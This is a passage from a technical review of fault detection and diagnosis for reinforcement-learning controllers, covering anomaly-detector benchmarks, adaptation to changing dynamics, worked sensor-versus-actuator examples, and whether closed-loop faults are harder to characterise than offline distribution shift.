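| Nearest neighbours | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.76 |
| LSTM | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.29 / 0.59 | 0.31 / 0.55 |
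| LSTM, with actions | 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.57 |
| RIQN | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.46 |
| PEDM | 0.55 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.47 / 0.90 |

The Gaussian, mixture, isolation-forest and nearest-neighbour methods measure how unusual the data are compared with normal runs. LSTM and RIQN are recurrent networks that predict observations. The 12% for Reacher has no minus sign in the paper, but it is almost certainly a loss, because rewards in this task are negative and they fell as the force increased in a separate test.

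No detector was much good at detecting minor disturbances. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because these disturbances reduced the policy's reward by at most 1%. More surprisingly, many scores were far below 0.5, which means that normal steps tended to look more abnormal than disturbed ones. In CartPole and Pusher, the machine first moves into a stable position and then stays there. The opening movement makes up little of the training data, so detectors that look for rare data give it high anomaly scores even though nothing is wrong.

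In CartPole under severe disturbances, detectors performed better when they had access to the agent's actions. The policy corrected the disturbances so well that the observations stayed in familiar regions, and detectors without the actions scored between 0.39 and 0.55. Adding the actions raised the nearest-neighbour method from 0.49 to 0.65, and PEDM, which models the expected effect of each action, reached 0.96.

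In HalfCheetah, the policy lost 15% of its reward, and the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.92 even without the actions as input. Presumably the disturbances pushed the runner out of its normal gait, which made the observations unusual. Adding actions to a detector does not always help; in Reacher, it slightly lowered the nearest-neighbour score.

Haider and colleagues increased the outside force in Reacher from one set of runs to the next, and PEDM detected the disturbance well even when the loss of reward was small. An alarm might therefore come before serious harm, at least for a sudden and constant force. The experiments included no ramps or bursts, and the policy could always observe the full state, so the severe-case scores of 0.85 to 0.96 are a poor guide to how well PEDM would detect slow wear or gusty wind.

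### Policies in a world that keeps changing

Some research on changing dynamics still holds them fixed within each run. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026), for example, lets the dynamics change between runs but, for simplicity, not during them. Other recent papers test changes during a run, mostly to see whether a policy can cope with them.

In *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics*, Yoshimura and Tanaka (2026) multiplied the ground friction in HalfCheetah at step 500. They compared an ordinary fixed policy with an adaptive one that also receives a prediction of the next state as input. A small network makes this prediction and is updated after every step, while the policy's own weights stay frozen.

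| Friction from step 500 | Reward, ordinary policy | Reward, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6,540 | 5,046 |
| 4 times normal | 5,358 | 5,261 |
| 7 times normal | 3,396 | 5,022 |
| 10 times normal | 3,054 | 3,777 |

If a run lasts the usual 1,000 steps, the ordinary policy earns about 3,270 before the friction changes, which implies that it earned almost nothing afterwards at seven or ten times the normal friction. The adaptive version lost almost nothing at seven times normal friction and kept roughly half its usual rate of reward at ten times. But it earned 23% less than the ordinary policy when friction was normal, a considerable drawback if changes are rare.

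Yoshimura and Tanaka also applied a periodic wind force, A · cos(ωt), to the cart in CartPole. At A = 8, the ordinary policy scored 96 and the adaptive version scored 930. At A = 9.5, both scored below 100. In the standard task, the controller pushes the cart with a force of 10, so a wind this strong may leave any controller too little force to balance the pole.

A policy can also handle repeated changes if it keeps re-estimating the dynamics from recent observations. *DADP* (2026) tested such a policy on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. The policy had trained only on runs with constant friction, and scored about 4,100 there. It scored 4,348 when friction rose steadily during a run, 4,105 when friction fell steadily, and 4,194 when friction took a new random value every 50 steps. The score dropped noticeably, to 3,772, only when friction jumped between a low and a high value every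 50 steps.

Knowing about a change helps an agent only if it can use the information. Keplinger and colleagues tested agents in CartPole with a continually changing pole mass. A planner that searches through possible future actions scored 703 when notified of the changes and 149 when not. AlphaZero, which combines such a search with a trained network, scored slightly lower with notification (204) than without it (251). A policy trained in advance with a standard method scored 101 with notification and 96 without it.

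## Telling one fault from another

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but fixing the fault also requires knowing which part failed and how. Diagnosis means working this out, and the record of a run does not always contain the answer.

### Two faults with the same readings

An invented machine has one state x, one sensor and one actuator. The state might be a cart's distance from its target. It changes according to

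x′ = 0.9x + 0.1u

where x′ is the next state and u is the command. The controller sees only a reading y and sets u = −4y. When everything works, y = x, so x′ = 0.5x and the distance halves at every step.

Suppose the sensor develops a bias of 1, so that y = x + 1. A monitor cannot see x, so it has to work with y and u. Substituting x = y − 1 gives

y′ = x′ + 1 = 0.9(y − 1) + 0.1u + 1 = 0.9y + 0.1u + 0.1

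Now suppose that the sensor works but the actuator adds 1 to every command. Then y = x, and

y′ = 0.9y + 0.1(u + 1) = 0.9y + 0.1u + 0.1

The two equations are identical. With u = −4y, both become y′ = 0.5y + 0.1, which settles at y = 0.2 and u = −0.8. But the true state is −0.8 with the biased sensor and 0.2 with the offset actuator, so the biased sensor leaves the cart four times as far from its target, and on the opposite side.

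Only the onset differs. The table assumes that the cart was at rest at 0 when the fault began.

| Steps since onset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, biased sensor | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Reading, offset actuator | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.2 |

The biased reading immediately jumps by 1 and then falls back, while the other rises slowly. Ten steps later, the machine's numbers are almost the same in both cases.

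A slow drift largely removes even this clue. If the bias at step t is bₜ, it adds bₜ₊₁ − 0.9bₜ to the equation for y, while an actuator offset of oₜ adds 0.1oₜ. The readings are therefore exactly the same when

oₜ = 10bₜ₊₁ − 9bₜ

An actuator fault would produce the same readings as a sudden sensor bias of 1 only if the actuator were off by 10 for a single step and by 1 from then on, which would be a strange fault. A bias that grows by 0.01 per step is harder to tell from an actuator fault, because the actuator only has to be off by 0.1 at the start and drift by 0.01 per step. That is a believable fault, and its initial jump moves the reading by just 0.01, which ordinary noise could hide.

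### What can settle the question

Adding a second, healthy sensor makes it possible to tell a biased sensor from a faulty actuator. The two sensors' readings differ by 1 if the first sensor is biased and match if the actuator is at fault. A difference alone does not show which sensor is wrong.

Another option is a test action, such as cutting power to the actuator. If this brings the actuator's force to zero, the cart settles at 0, where a biased sensor reads 1 and a healthy one reads 0. Pushing the cart against a stop at a known position would also expose the bias. Trying different commands does not help here, because the equation y′ = 0.9y + 0.1u + 0.1 holds for every u.

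Different commands do help with some other faults. An actuator stuck at 0.2 also settles at y = 0.2 and u = −0.8, so it makes a third suspect:

| Test | Biased sensor | Offset actuator | Stuck actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal control | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hold the command at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cut power to the actuator | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the reading at which the machine settles. No single row separates all three faults, but the last two rows together do.

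Matei, Zhenirovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Joint feedback control and fault diagnosis disambiguation*, studied this problem on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Each fault lowered the cap on one rotor's squared speed by 60%. They flew the drone between two hovering positions under normal control and gave their diagnosis program perfect measurements. The program gave each rotor a 0.25 probability of being faulty, whichever one was at fault, because normal control did not push the rotors hard enough for the lower cap to affect the measurements. Matei and colleagues therefore compute small changes to the commands to make the readings under the four faults as different as possible, while still requiring the drone to reach its destination.

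Some methods need a list of possible faults. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for linear systems that needs only limits on how large the faults and disturbances can be. The controller chooses commands that help rule out possible explanations, then returns to normal control as its estimates improve. In simulation, it identified faults faster than passive observation did.

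Knowing how often each part fails is the easiest way to tell faults apart, but it gives only odds. If this kind of sensor fails ten times as often as this kind of actuator, the odds are ten to one that the sensor is at fault. Readings that are equally likely under both faults leave those odds unchanged, however many there are.

### The diagnosis problem for a trained policy

Natan, Stern and Kalech set out a version of this problem for reinforcement learning. In their 2026 paper, Natan and colleagues start with a policy π, a simulator χ of the healthy system, and a series of observations Obs. A consistency function returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the policy and the healthy simulator produced the observations. A diagnosis problem arises when

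consistent(Obs, π, χ) ≤ T

for a chosen threshold T. The solution is an explanation that fits the observations and identifies the root cause.

How specific a diagnosis can be depends on the diagnoser's fault model. A weak fault model describes only how healthy parts behave, so the diagnoser can label a part abnormal but can't describe what the part is doing. This may be enough when a production line has to restart and someone can simply replace the part. A strong fault model also describes each way a part can fail, and the diagnosis names one of them. Engineers could use that to retrain the policy or compensate for the fault.

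The "parts" here are actions. A coarse diagnosis might be that "accelerate left" is faulty in every state, while a finer one might be that it is faulty in a particular state, which requires checking many more possibilities.

The 2024 paper by Natan and colleagues gives an algorithm for each kind of fault model. It illustrates the algorithms with the earlier MountainCar example, where accelerating left has no effect and the policy first commands that action at step 6. The diagnoser sees the state only at the start and after steps 5, 7 and 10.

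The weak-model algorithm simulates a healthy run and compares it with the observed states. They match at step 5 and differ at step 7, so the fault first took effect at step 6 or 7. (The algorithm also returns step 5, although the paper's own theorem rules it out.)

The strong-model algorithm simulates one run for each candidate fault and discards a candidate when its run contradicts an observation. Suppose there are three candidates:

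- Accelerating left does nothing.
- Accelerating right does nothing.
- Accelerating left moves the car right.

The observation at step 5 rules out the fault in accelerating right, because the policy has already used that action three times. The other two candidates differ only when the policy commands "left", so the observation at step 7 is the first that can tell them apart. It rules out the reversed acceleration and leaves the true fault.

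Natan and colleagues prove that the algorithm never discards a candidate that fits all the observations, but they assume that the true fault is on the list of candidates. If it is missing, the algorithm can return a wrong answer without warning, because it stops once one candidate remains and does not check that candidate against later observations.

### Intermittent faults, missing data and randomness

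Both algorithms assume that the fault persists, that the environment has no randomness, and that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. The 2026 paper describes what happens when these assumptions fail.

If a fault is intermittent, the diagnoser has to consider at each step both that the action failed and that it didn't. In the worst case, where the fault can affect every action and only the first and last states are visible, a run of n steps has 2ⁿ possible histories, or about a million for 20 steps. Seeing the intermediate states helps greatly because the diagnoser can then check each step separately.

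Observations may be missing for whole time steps, as in the MountainCar example, or each observation may omit some of the state's variables. Either gap can leave several diagnoses that fit the available observations equally well.

When the environment is random, one surprising outcome no longer proves a fault. The main engine of the lander from the section on actuator faults slows the craft with probability 0.9 when healthy, 0.1 when dead and 0.66 with a loose connection. Starting from even odds, reaching odds of 100 to 1 against a healthy engine takes roughly three firings on average if the engine is dead, but about 22 if the connection is loose, which may be more than a short descent includes.

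A random policy makes diagnosis more uncertain because the diagnoser can no longer infer the action from the state. A log of the commands would solve this, but the formal problem provides only the observed states.

### A benchmark without scores

Natan and colleagues released recorded runs from seven Gymnasium environments so that others could test diagnosis algorithms. Acrobot, CartPole, MountainCar and Taxi respond predictably to actions, while FrozenLake, Breakout and Pong include randomness. A fault mode is a rule that takes the commanded action and returns the one the machine executes, which may be the same. Each environment has ten fault modes, except CartPole, which has three because its agent can only push left or right. Another setting gives the probability that the fault occurs at each step, and a probability of 1 makes it persistent.

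Natan and colleagues recorded ten runs of up to 200 steps for each combination of settings. The paper gives totals of 3,000 trajectories for CartPole and 10,000 for the other six environments, but it is unclear whether the 10,000 is for each environment or for all six. It is probably for each, since 10,000 does not divide evenly by six and the ratio of 10,000 to 3,000 matches the ratio of fault modes. That would make 63,000 trajectories in all. All states are visible, but users can hide some to create harder problems.

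Because every fault replaces an action, the benchmark cannot test whether an algorithm can tell a bad sensor from a bad actuator. It also has no baseline for diagnostic accuracy. The 2026 paper reports no diagnosis results, and the experiments in the 2024 paper measured only running time. The strong-model algorithm's running time grew in proportion to the number of candidate faults, and both algorithms ran up to 6.5 times faster when more states were visible.

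### Later results on robots and robot software

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately its method identifies faulty sensors on a simulated Unitree Go2. The method treats the walking policy as a black box and fits a simpler model to its inputs and outputs. This model splits each joint command into a regular walking rhythm and a correction, then splits the correction into a contribution from each sensor. When a correction is abnormal for that point in the stride, the method adds up how strongly each sensor pushed it in the abnormal direction and identifies the sensor with the highest total as faulty.

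There were 34 sensors or sensor groups to choose from and 37 faults, including offsets, stuck readings, drift and dropout. Every method had 16 faulty runs for each fault.

| Method | Correct sensor named, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the real policy to each input | 33 |
| Ziegler and colleagues' simple model | 27 |
| Sensor furthest from its normal readings | 8 |
| Boosted decision trees in place of the simple model | 5 |

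Blaming the sensor with the strangest readings worked badly, presumably because one false reading soon makes healthy sensors read strangely too. The decision trees predicted the policy's normal commands as accurately as the simple model did, so a model that predicts normal behaviour well may still be useless for diagnosis. The best method needs access to the policy's internals, which an outside monitor may lack.

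Ziegler and colleagues selected ten of the 37 faults partly because an early version of their method did well on them. The method identified the right sensor for eight of those ten and for 19 of the other 27, so the selection did not inflate the score much. On two other four-legged robots, it was right for six of 13 faults and eight of 13. All the faults were in sensors, and the main diagnosis test assumed that a fault was present, so these results do not show whether the method would mistake a weak motor for a sensor fault.

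Other robots learn to recognise motor faults from labelled examples. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a network to estimate, from the robot's body sensors, the probability that each of 12 leg joints is faulty. The simulator supplies the labels. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* does the same with a window of recent observations, because a single measurement is not always enough to identify a failed actuator. Such a network resembles a strong fault model, though it learns what each fault looks like instead of simulating it. It may give misleading answers for faults it was not trained on.

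Language models can also attempt diagnosis, but they seem to need a simulator's help. *RoboDx* (2026) gave four models the same observations of faulty robot software and asked for the cause. They were right on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. With the simulator's output for every candidate cause as well, they were right on 89 to 94. Asking the models to predict those outputs themselves did not detectably improve their results. The observations were therefore nearly always enough to identify the cause, but the models lacked an accurate account of what each fault would produce.

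An error in a simulator may lead to a false diagnosis of a fault in a healthy machine. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) presents a method for finding such errors. The method identified the right physical quantity, such as a mass or a length, in all seven cases where one quantity was wrong. In seven other cases, such as two swapped observations, no change to a quantity could explain the error, and the method correctly identified none. Measurement noise reduced the number of correct and accurate answers in the first group to as few as two of seven.

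### Fault isolation with an exact model

Control engineers have studied diagnosis for decades under the name "fault isolation", usually with a mathematical model of the machine. They compute several residuals and design each one so that some faults affect it and others do not. The pattern of non-zero residuals then identifies the fault.

Varga (2007), in *Fault Detection and Isolation of Actuator Failures for a Large Transport Aircraft*, gives a small example. An actuator moves one of an aircraft's control surfaces, two sensors measure the surface's angle, and a model predicts the angle from the command. This allows three comparisons:

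| Fault | Sensor 1 against sensor 2 | Sensor 2 against model | Sensor 1 against model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator | Agree | Differ | Differ |
| Sensor 1 | Differ | Agree | Differ |
| Sensor 2 | Differ | Differ | Agree |

Each fault has its own pattern, as long as only one occurs at a time. The model does the work of a third sensor.

Varga then applied the approach to a Boeing 747 with 11 control surfaces. With the aircraft's usual measurements, Varga could narrow a fault down to a group, such as the two inner elevators, but not to a single surface. The left and right inner elevators have the same effect on the aircraft's pitch, so its motion cannot show which one has failed. Adding six surface-angle sensors was enough to isolate all 11 faults. *Sensor placement for fault isolation in linear differential-algebraic systems* (Frisk, Krysander and Åslund, 2009) gives an algorithm for finding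 which added sensors would make a given set of faults distinguishable.

The 747 result assumes an exact linear model of steady, level flight. Varga lists gusts, sensor noise, errors in the aircraft's mass and faults in the added sensors as problems still to solve, so the result is a best case.

Even a perfect model cannot identify every fault. Joshi, González and Upchurch (2014), in *Identifiability of Additive Actuator and Sensor Faults by State Augmentation*, worked out exactly when one can identify constant faults in a linear system. One condition is that there must be at least as many sensor outputs as stuck actuators and biased sensors combined. The cart from the start of this section shows why. If its sensor has an unknown bias b and its actuator an unknown offset o, then

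y′ = 0.9y + 0.1u + 0.1(b + o)

and the readings determine only the sum b + o. Someone who already knew which part was faulty could calculate the size of the fault.

Joshi and colleagues tested their conditions on models of an airliner and a small drone. For the airliner, they tested 195 combinations of actuator and sensor faults across different sets of sensors. Of these, 96 were impossible to identify, 73 of them because there were too few outputs. For the drone, 50 of 93 combinations were impossible to identify, and 49 of those involved a biased altitude reading. Altitude has no effect on the rest of the motion in the drone's model, so the altitude reading cannot be checked against the other sensors.

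More recent work relaxes the need for an exact linear model. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to estimate simultaneous sensor and actuator faults in nonlinear systems. It uses the angle between the sets of effects that two faults can each produce to measure how easily the faults can be told apart.

*Data-Driven Fault Isolation in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2025) also compares angles, but derives each fault's effects from recordings of the healthy machine, without an explicit model. It calls two faults indiscernible if, for some pair of starting states, the same commands lead to the same outputs. The biased sensor and the offset actuator on the cart meet this definition, with starting states of −0.8 and 0.2.

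The recordings must contain varied enough commands. Engineers can ensure this by running the machine without feedback and choosing the inputs themselves. Logs from a trained policy may not be varied enough, because the policy computes its commands from the state and may rarely issue any others.

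## Are run-time faults harder to characterise than offline distribution shift?

Run-time faults look harder to characterise than the differences between fixed datasets that image researchers study, because two different faults, such as the biased sensor and the offset actuator, can leave the same record. Müller and colleagues hold that sequential decisions make anomaly detection more complex, and Mittag and colleagues call the problem structurally distinct. Neither paper measures the difference in difficulty, which would be hard to do. An AUROC of 0.9 on photographs isn't comparable to an AUROC of 0.9 on a lander, because each depends on how large a shift the experimenter chose.

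The case therefore rests on argument, and each of its five premises faces a serious objection. "Characterise" is also ambiguous. It can mean detecting a fault, identifying the part that failed, or predicting how the fault will affect the agent, and a premise may be true but bear on only one of these.

### The policy shapes its own inputs

Offline, the test inputs have some distribution p_test(x), and nothing the model outputs will alter it. A control loop has no such fixed target. Let dₖ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s when k steps have passed since fault f began. One step later,

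dₖ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ dₖ(s) · π(a | s) · P_f(s′ | s, a)

where P_f is the transition function with the fault present. (For a sensor fault, P stays healthy and π(a | s) becomes the policy's average response to the false readings that state s produces.) Repeating the calculation gives a distribution that depends on the fault, the policy and the elapsed time, and also on where the agent was at onset. An engineer who records a worn motor under one policy learns what it does under that policy, up to the step at which the recording ends.

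For the cart in the previous section, a single formula shows all three. If the controller sets u = −g · y and the actuator adds o to every command, then k steps after onset the cart's distance from its target is

xₖ = o / (1 + g) · [1 − (0.9 − 0.1g)ᵏ]

An offset fault of o = 1 eventually moves the cart by 0.2 under the feedback policy used earlier (g = 4), and by 1.0 with no feedback (g = 0). Good control therefore makes the fault harder to detect from the state alone.

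Feedback can also make a fault worse. Suppose the actuator is healthy but the sensor's readings are 40% too large. Each step now multiplies the cart's distance from its target by 0.9 − 0.14g. With g = 4 the factor is 0.34, and the cart returns to its target faster than it would with a healthy sensor. With g = 15 the factor is −1.2, so the cart overshoots further each time, and an error of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 25 steps. The controller with g = 15 is stable when the sensor works, and it would conceal the actuator offset better than the weaker controller, holding the resulting error to about 0.06.

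*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, describes the same effect in stabilisers, which can overcompensate for faulty feedback until they shake the machine instead of steadying it. Errors can also compound through the agent's surroundings. In an example by Müller and colleagues, a robot drives over a shelf that has moved, and the fallen products then block its way and damage it.

The same kind of damage can be masked or cause sudden failure. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew small drones with progressively shorter propeller blades. With 10% of a blade missing, an autonomous drone followed almost the same path as an intact one. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at about 30% it did so consistently. A similar drone with different control software could still hover at 55%. The comparison is loose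 because both controllers were conventional and a human flew the second drone, but it suggests that the effect of a fault can depend heavily on the controller.

The damage did leave a trace in the rotor speeds. A system near instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement is more similar to the previous one. The probability that this similarity was higher with damage than without, which is equivalent to an AUROC, was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. The hidden 10% damage was therefore detectable on average over many flights but hardly in a single one.

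Control engineers can get around masking by watching the residual instead of the state. When the actuator has an offset of 1, the cart's residual, y′ − (0.9y + 0.1u), is 0.1 at every step whatever the value of g, so feedback shrinks the displacement but not the residual. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. In its model of a control loop, the influence of a fault separates from the normal response, and the output residual is enough to detect the fault. An older study, *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), acknowledges that feedback makes faults harder to detect, but its residual-based methods detected all three faults in a helicopter test and told them apart.

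This answer depends on how accurate the model used to compute the residual is. An engineer can write down the equation for a cart, but a walking robot's equation usually has to be estimated from fault-free runs. If errors compound, the robot ends up in states those runs never covered, where the model is wrong for reasons unrelated to the fault. A large residual there still justifies an alarm, but it no longer measures the fault. In the 2026 analysis, unknown disturbances also enter the same residual as faults, so a gust and a failing motor can both raise it.

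A different objection is that ordinary predictive models can change their own data as well. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant more interest for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model θ\* is "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

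θ\* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ\*)

where ℓ is the loss on one example Z. In one of their toy problems, retraining on the data from model θ gives the new parameter μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the feedback. If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25.

So a model can catch up with a shift that it causes, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that each retrained model may bring the same problem back. Perdomo and colleagues' result required the data to respond smoothly to small changes in the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops that requirement and finds stable models with exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method that also did without it.

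The objection correctly holds that feedback is not peculiar to reinforcement learning. The important distinction is between open and closed loops, and a bank's credit model can operate in a closed loop. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map D(·) stays fixed, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. A fault changes the map, so the same frozen policy produces different data on Tuesday than it did on Monday, and there may be no second deployment in which to find out why.

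### Different faults can leave the same record

The biased sensor and the offset actuator show that this can happen in a control loop. One objection is that offline shift has the same weakness.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so the pictures alone could not reveal the change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, unlabelled test data determine a classifier's accuracy only if they also determine the correct relation between inputs and labels.

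They illustrate it with two kinds of shift that can produce identical inputs, and an invented clinic shows how. Suppose a classifier diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs. In the training data, half the patients had flu, and 90% of those with flu coughed, as did 30% of the rest. The classifier was right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%. There are two simple explanations:

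- An outbreak has raised the share of patients with flu to 80%, and flu looks the same as before. Researchers call this label shift, and the classifier's accuracy is now 86%.
- More people with coughs are coming to the clinic, and a cough is as good a sign of flu as it ever was. This is covariate shift, and the accuracy is now 78%.

The record of coughs is the same in both cases, although accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other.

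Ambiguity therefore affects both offline distribution shift and control loops, though the remedies differ. The clinic can test a few hundred patients for flu. Nobody can label a robot's time steps this way while it runs, but each new observation shows what the last action did, which is a partial check that the clinic's unlabelled records lack.

How much that check reveals depends on the policy. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, describe a machine with two control inputs and the possibility that the second has lost half its effect. If the controller only ever uses the first input, the healthy and the faulty model predict the same readings forever. Kong and colleagues measure how well a set of commands separates the true fault from its rivals. With one sensor, their measure is

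λ = min over rivals m of the average of (ŷ_true − ŷₘ)² / Sₘ

where ŷ is the reading that each model predicts, Sₘ is the variance of the prediction error under model m, and the average runs over the latest N steps. When λ is zero, at least one wrong diagnosis predicts exactly what the right one does.

### Nobody has a labelled sample of the faults

Researchers studying offline distribution shift can compare the two datasets directly, but a deployed agent's monitor has only data from normal operation. Müller and colleagues assume that normal data are cheap to collect, while abnormal data are scarce, expensive and in most cases impossible to collect. They also call for research on anomalies too complex to anticipate, which no list of faults could fully cover.

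A detector can work from a good description of normal behaviour, without examples of faults. Image researchers face the same problem when they build a classifier that must reject kinds of object missing from its training data. Simulators can also produce labelled faults in any quantity, as shown by work on networks that recognise failed leg joints.

An incomplete list of possible faults causes trouble when a program has to name the fault. Kong and colleagues simulated two connected water tanks with three possible leaks, and in a fifth of the trials the true fault was missing from the program's list. A standard method, which only compares the listed faults with each other, ended up wrong in 20% of trials because it always gave the unlisted fault a listed name. They added a test that rejects any fault model whose prediction errors are the wrong size, and a rule that starts again from equal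 odds if the test rejects every model. The failure rate then fell towards zero as the program used longer stretches of data.

The program can detect an unlisted fault if the fault produces readings that no listed model can explain, but it can report only that the fault is not on its list. The shortage of examples does little to prevent an alarm, but it leaves the operator not knowing what to repair or what will happen next.

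### Normal behaviour changes during a run

Normal behaviour can change during a run, whereas a dataset of photographs can be shuffled without changing anything. A healthy lander falls, brakes and then stands on its pad, so a speed that is normal at step 20 would be alarming at step 400. Detectors' scores drift even during fault-free runs, so comparing late steps with early ones can lead to a false alarm at the end of a landing.

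The objection is that the laws of motion do not change between step 20 and step 400. If the monitor sees the true state and the command, it can ask at each step whether this state and this command should have led to that next state. Suppose P₀ is the healthy transition function and P_f the one with a fault. The evidence for the fault from a whole run τ is then

log [p_f(τ) / p₀(τ)] = Σₜ log [P_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P₀(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

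The starting state and the policy appear in both probabilities and cancel. A long history has become a sum of local tests, and the closed loop has dropped out of the formula. (If the fault is a memory error that alters the policy itself, the policy terms differ and do not cancel.)

Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, show that such tests are possible even without an explicit formula for P₀. Their method learns from pairs of successive states how the probability of the next state varies, and adds up the evidence for a change. They prove guarantees about false alarms and detection delay, assuming that the process forgets its starting point at a uniform rate. That assumption suits a machine that runs continuously better than a single landing.

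This is the strongest objection to the argument, but it assumes that the monitor can observe the state. When readings arrive late or the noise is correlated over time, each observation depends on more than the previous one, so the sum no longer splits into independent steps. A learned model also makes larger errors in some phases of a run than in others. As *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a large prediction error may mean only that the step was hard to predict.

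That paper measured how much each part of its detector contributed. Giving the model the command raised the AUROC by 0.010. At a middle severity, correcting for the time step added 0.009 and averaging the score over 20 steps added 0.040. The command might matter more elsewhere, because three of the four anomaly types in the comparison corrupted the recorded observations, where a state-only model can often detect the problem. Averaging over time gave the biggest gain, so the local tests were evidently too noisy to use one at a time.

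### The answer is needed within a few steps

Pooling takes time, which a safety monitor may not have. Suppose a fault shifts a residual by a quarter of its usual random spread, and the errors at different steps are independent. The monitor then needs (3 / 0.25)² = 144 steps for the average shift to reach three standard errors. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, that would be more than two fifths of the 334 steps left after onset. An offline researcher with 10,000 test images and no time pressure could detect a shift less than an eighth as large.

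The shortage of time matters for small, slow or rarely active faults, but large faults can be detected without combining evidence from several steps. The best detectors catch heavy sensor noise or dropout almost perfectly and within about a step. Even a few steps provide more data than an image classifier has when it must accept or reject each picture as it arrives, since it has only one sample.

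How much evidence of a change each step provides depends on the agent's policy. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, measure this by I_π, the average evidence per step under policy π. In their simulated warehouse, where the pattern of customer demand suddenly changes, the ordering policy that kept costs lowest before the change had an I_π of 2.56, while the most informative policy reached 8.45. When false alarms must be rare, the shortest possible average detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to I_π, so detecting the change takes about 3.3 times as long under the lowest-cost policy.

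### Acting to find out

The same result suggests that run-time research has an advantage over offline research, because an agent can choose a command for the information its outcome would provide, while a classifier cannot change the next photograph it receives.

Banerjee and colleagues let the warehouse agent probe only when it has some evidence that demand has changed. The agent keeps a running score of that evidence. Below a lower threshold it follows its normal policy, between the lower and upper thresholds it orders whatever is most informative, and above the upper one it switches to the policy for the new demand. In one setting, costs were 4,980 with passive monitoring and 4,579 with this scheme, and would have been 4,057 if the agent had known the moment of the change. Across the six settings, probing achieved between 29% and 43% of the savings over passive monitoring that this knowledge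 would have brought. This is a favourable case because the agent knew both demand patterns exactly.

The gains can be larger in diagnosis. Kong and colleagues simulated a satellite orbiting Mars that might have lost turning force about one of its three axes. When the satellite's normal controller chose the commands, the diagnosis program failed in more than 45% of trials, even with long stretches of data. When the program instead chose the commands that best separated the possible faults, failures fell rapidly. In the single trial they show in detail, the satellite's orientation followed a similar path under both sets of commands, so the probing did little to disrupt control.

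The choice of input can matter more than the size of the fault. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) applied 196 constant inputs to a system with the same fault. Some inputs revealed the fault in one step, while others took 42 or more. For cases where the change could be any of a finite list, *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) gives a procedure whose detection delay approaches the best possible for each change as the permitted time between false alarms grows.

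Gentle probing is slow. The method in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) limits the energy of the test signal to minimise disturbance to a feedback-controlled system. It took 400 steps to identify the correct model among five candidates. These were hard to tell apart because their parameters differed by only about half a percent from one to the next, but 400 steps is most of a lander's run. Stronger tests are quicker but riskier. Halving the permitted commands made Kong and colleagues' satellite diagnosis worse, but on a drone with a damaged propeller, the most informative manoeuvre may also cause a crash. A frozen policy will not run such tests by itself, so someone has to build a separate monitor that can override it.

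### Harder in which sense?

| Premise | Where it holds | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| The policy shapes its own inputs | Generally, in any closed loop; whether errors shrink or grow depends on the fault and the policy | Prediction, and detection from states alone |
| Different faults leave the same record | Some pairs of faults, under some commands; offline shifts have the same problem | Identification |
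| Nobody has a labelled sample | Generally, for faults that nobody foresaw | Identification and prediction |
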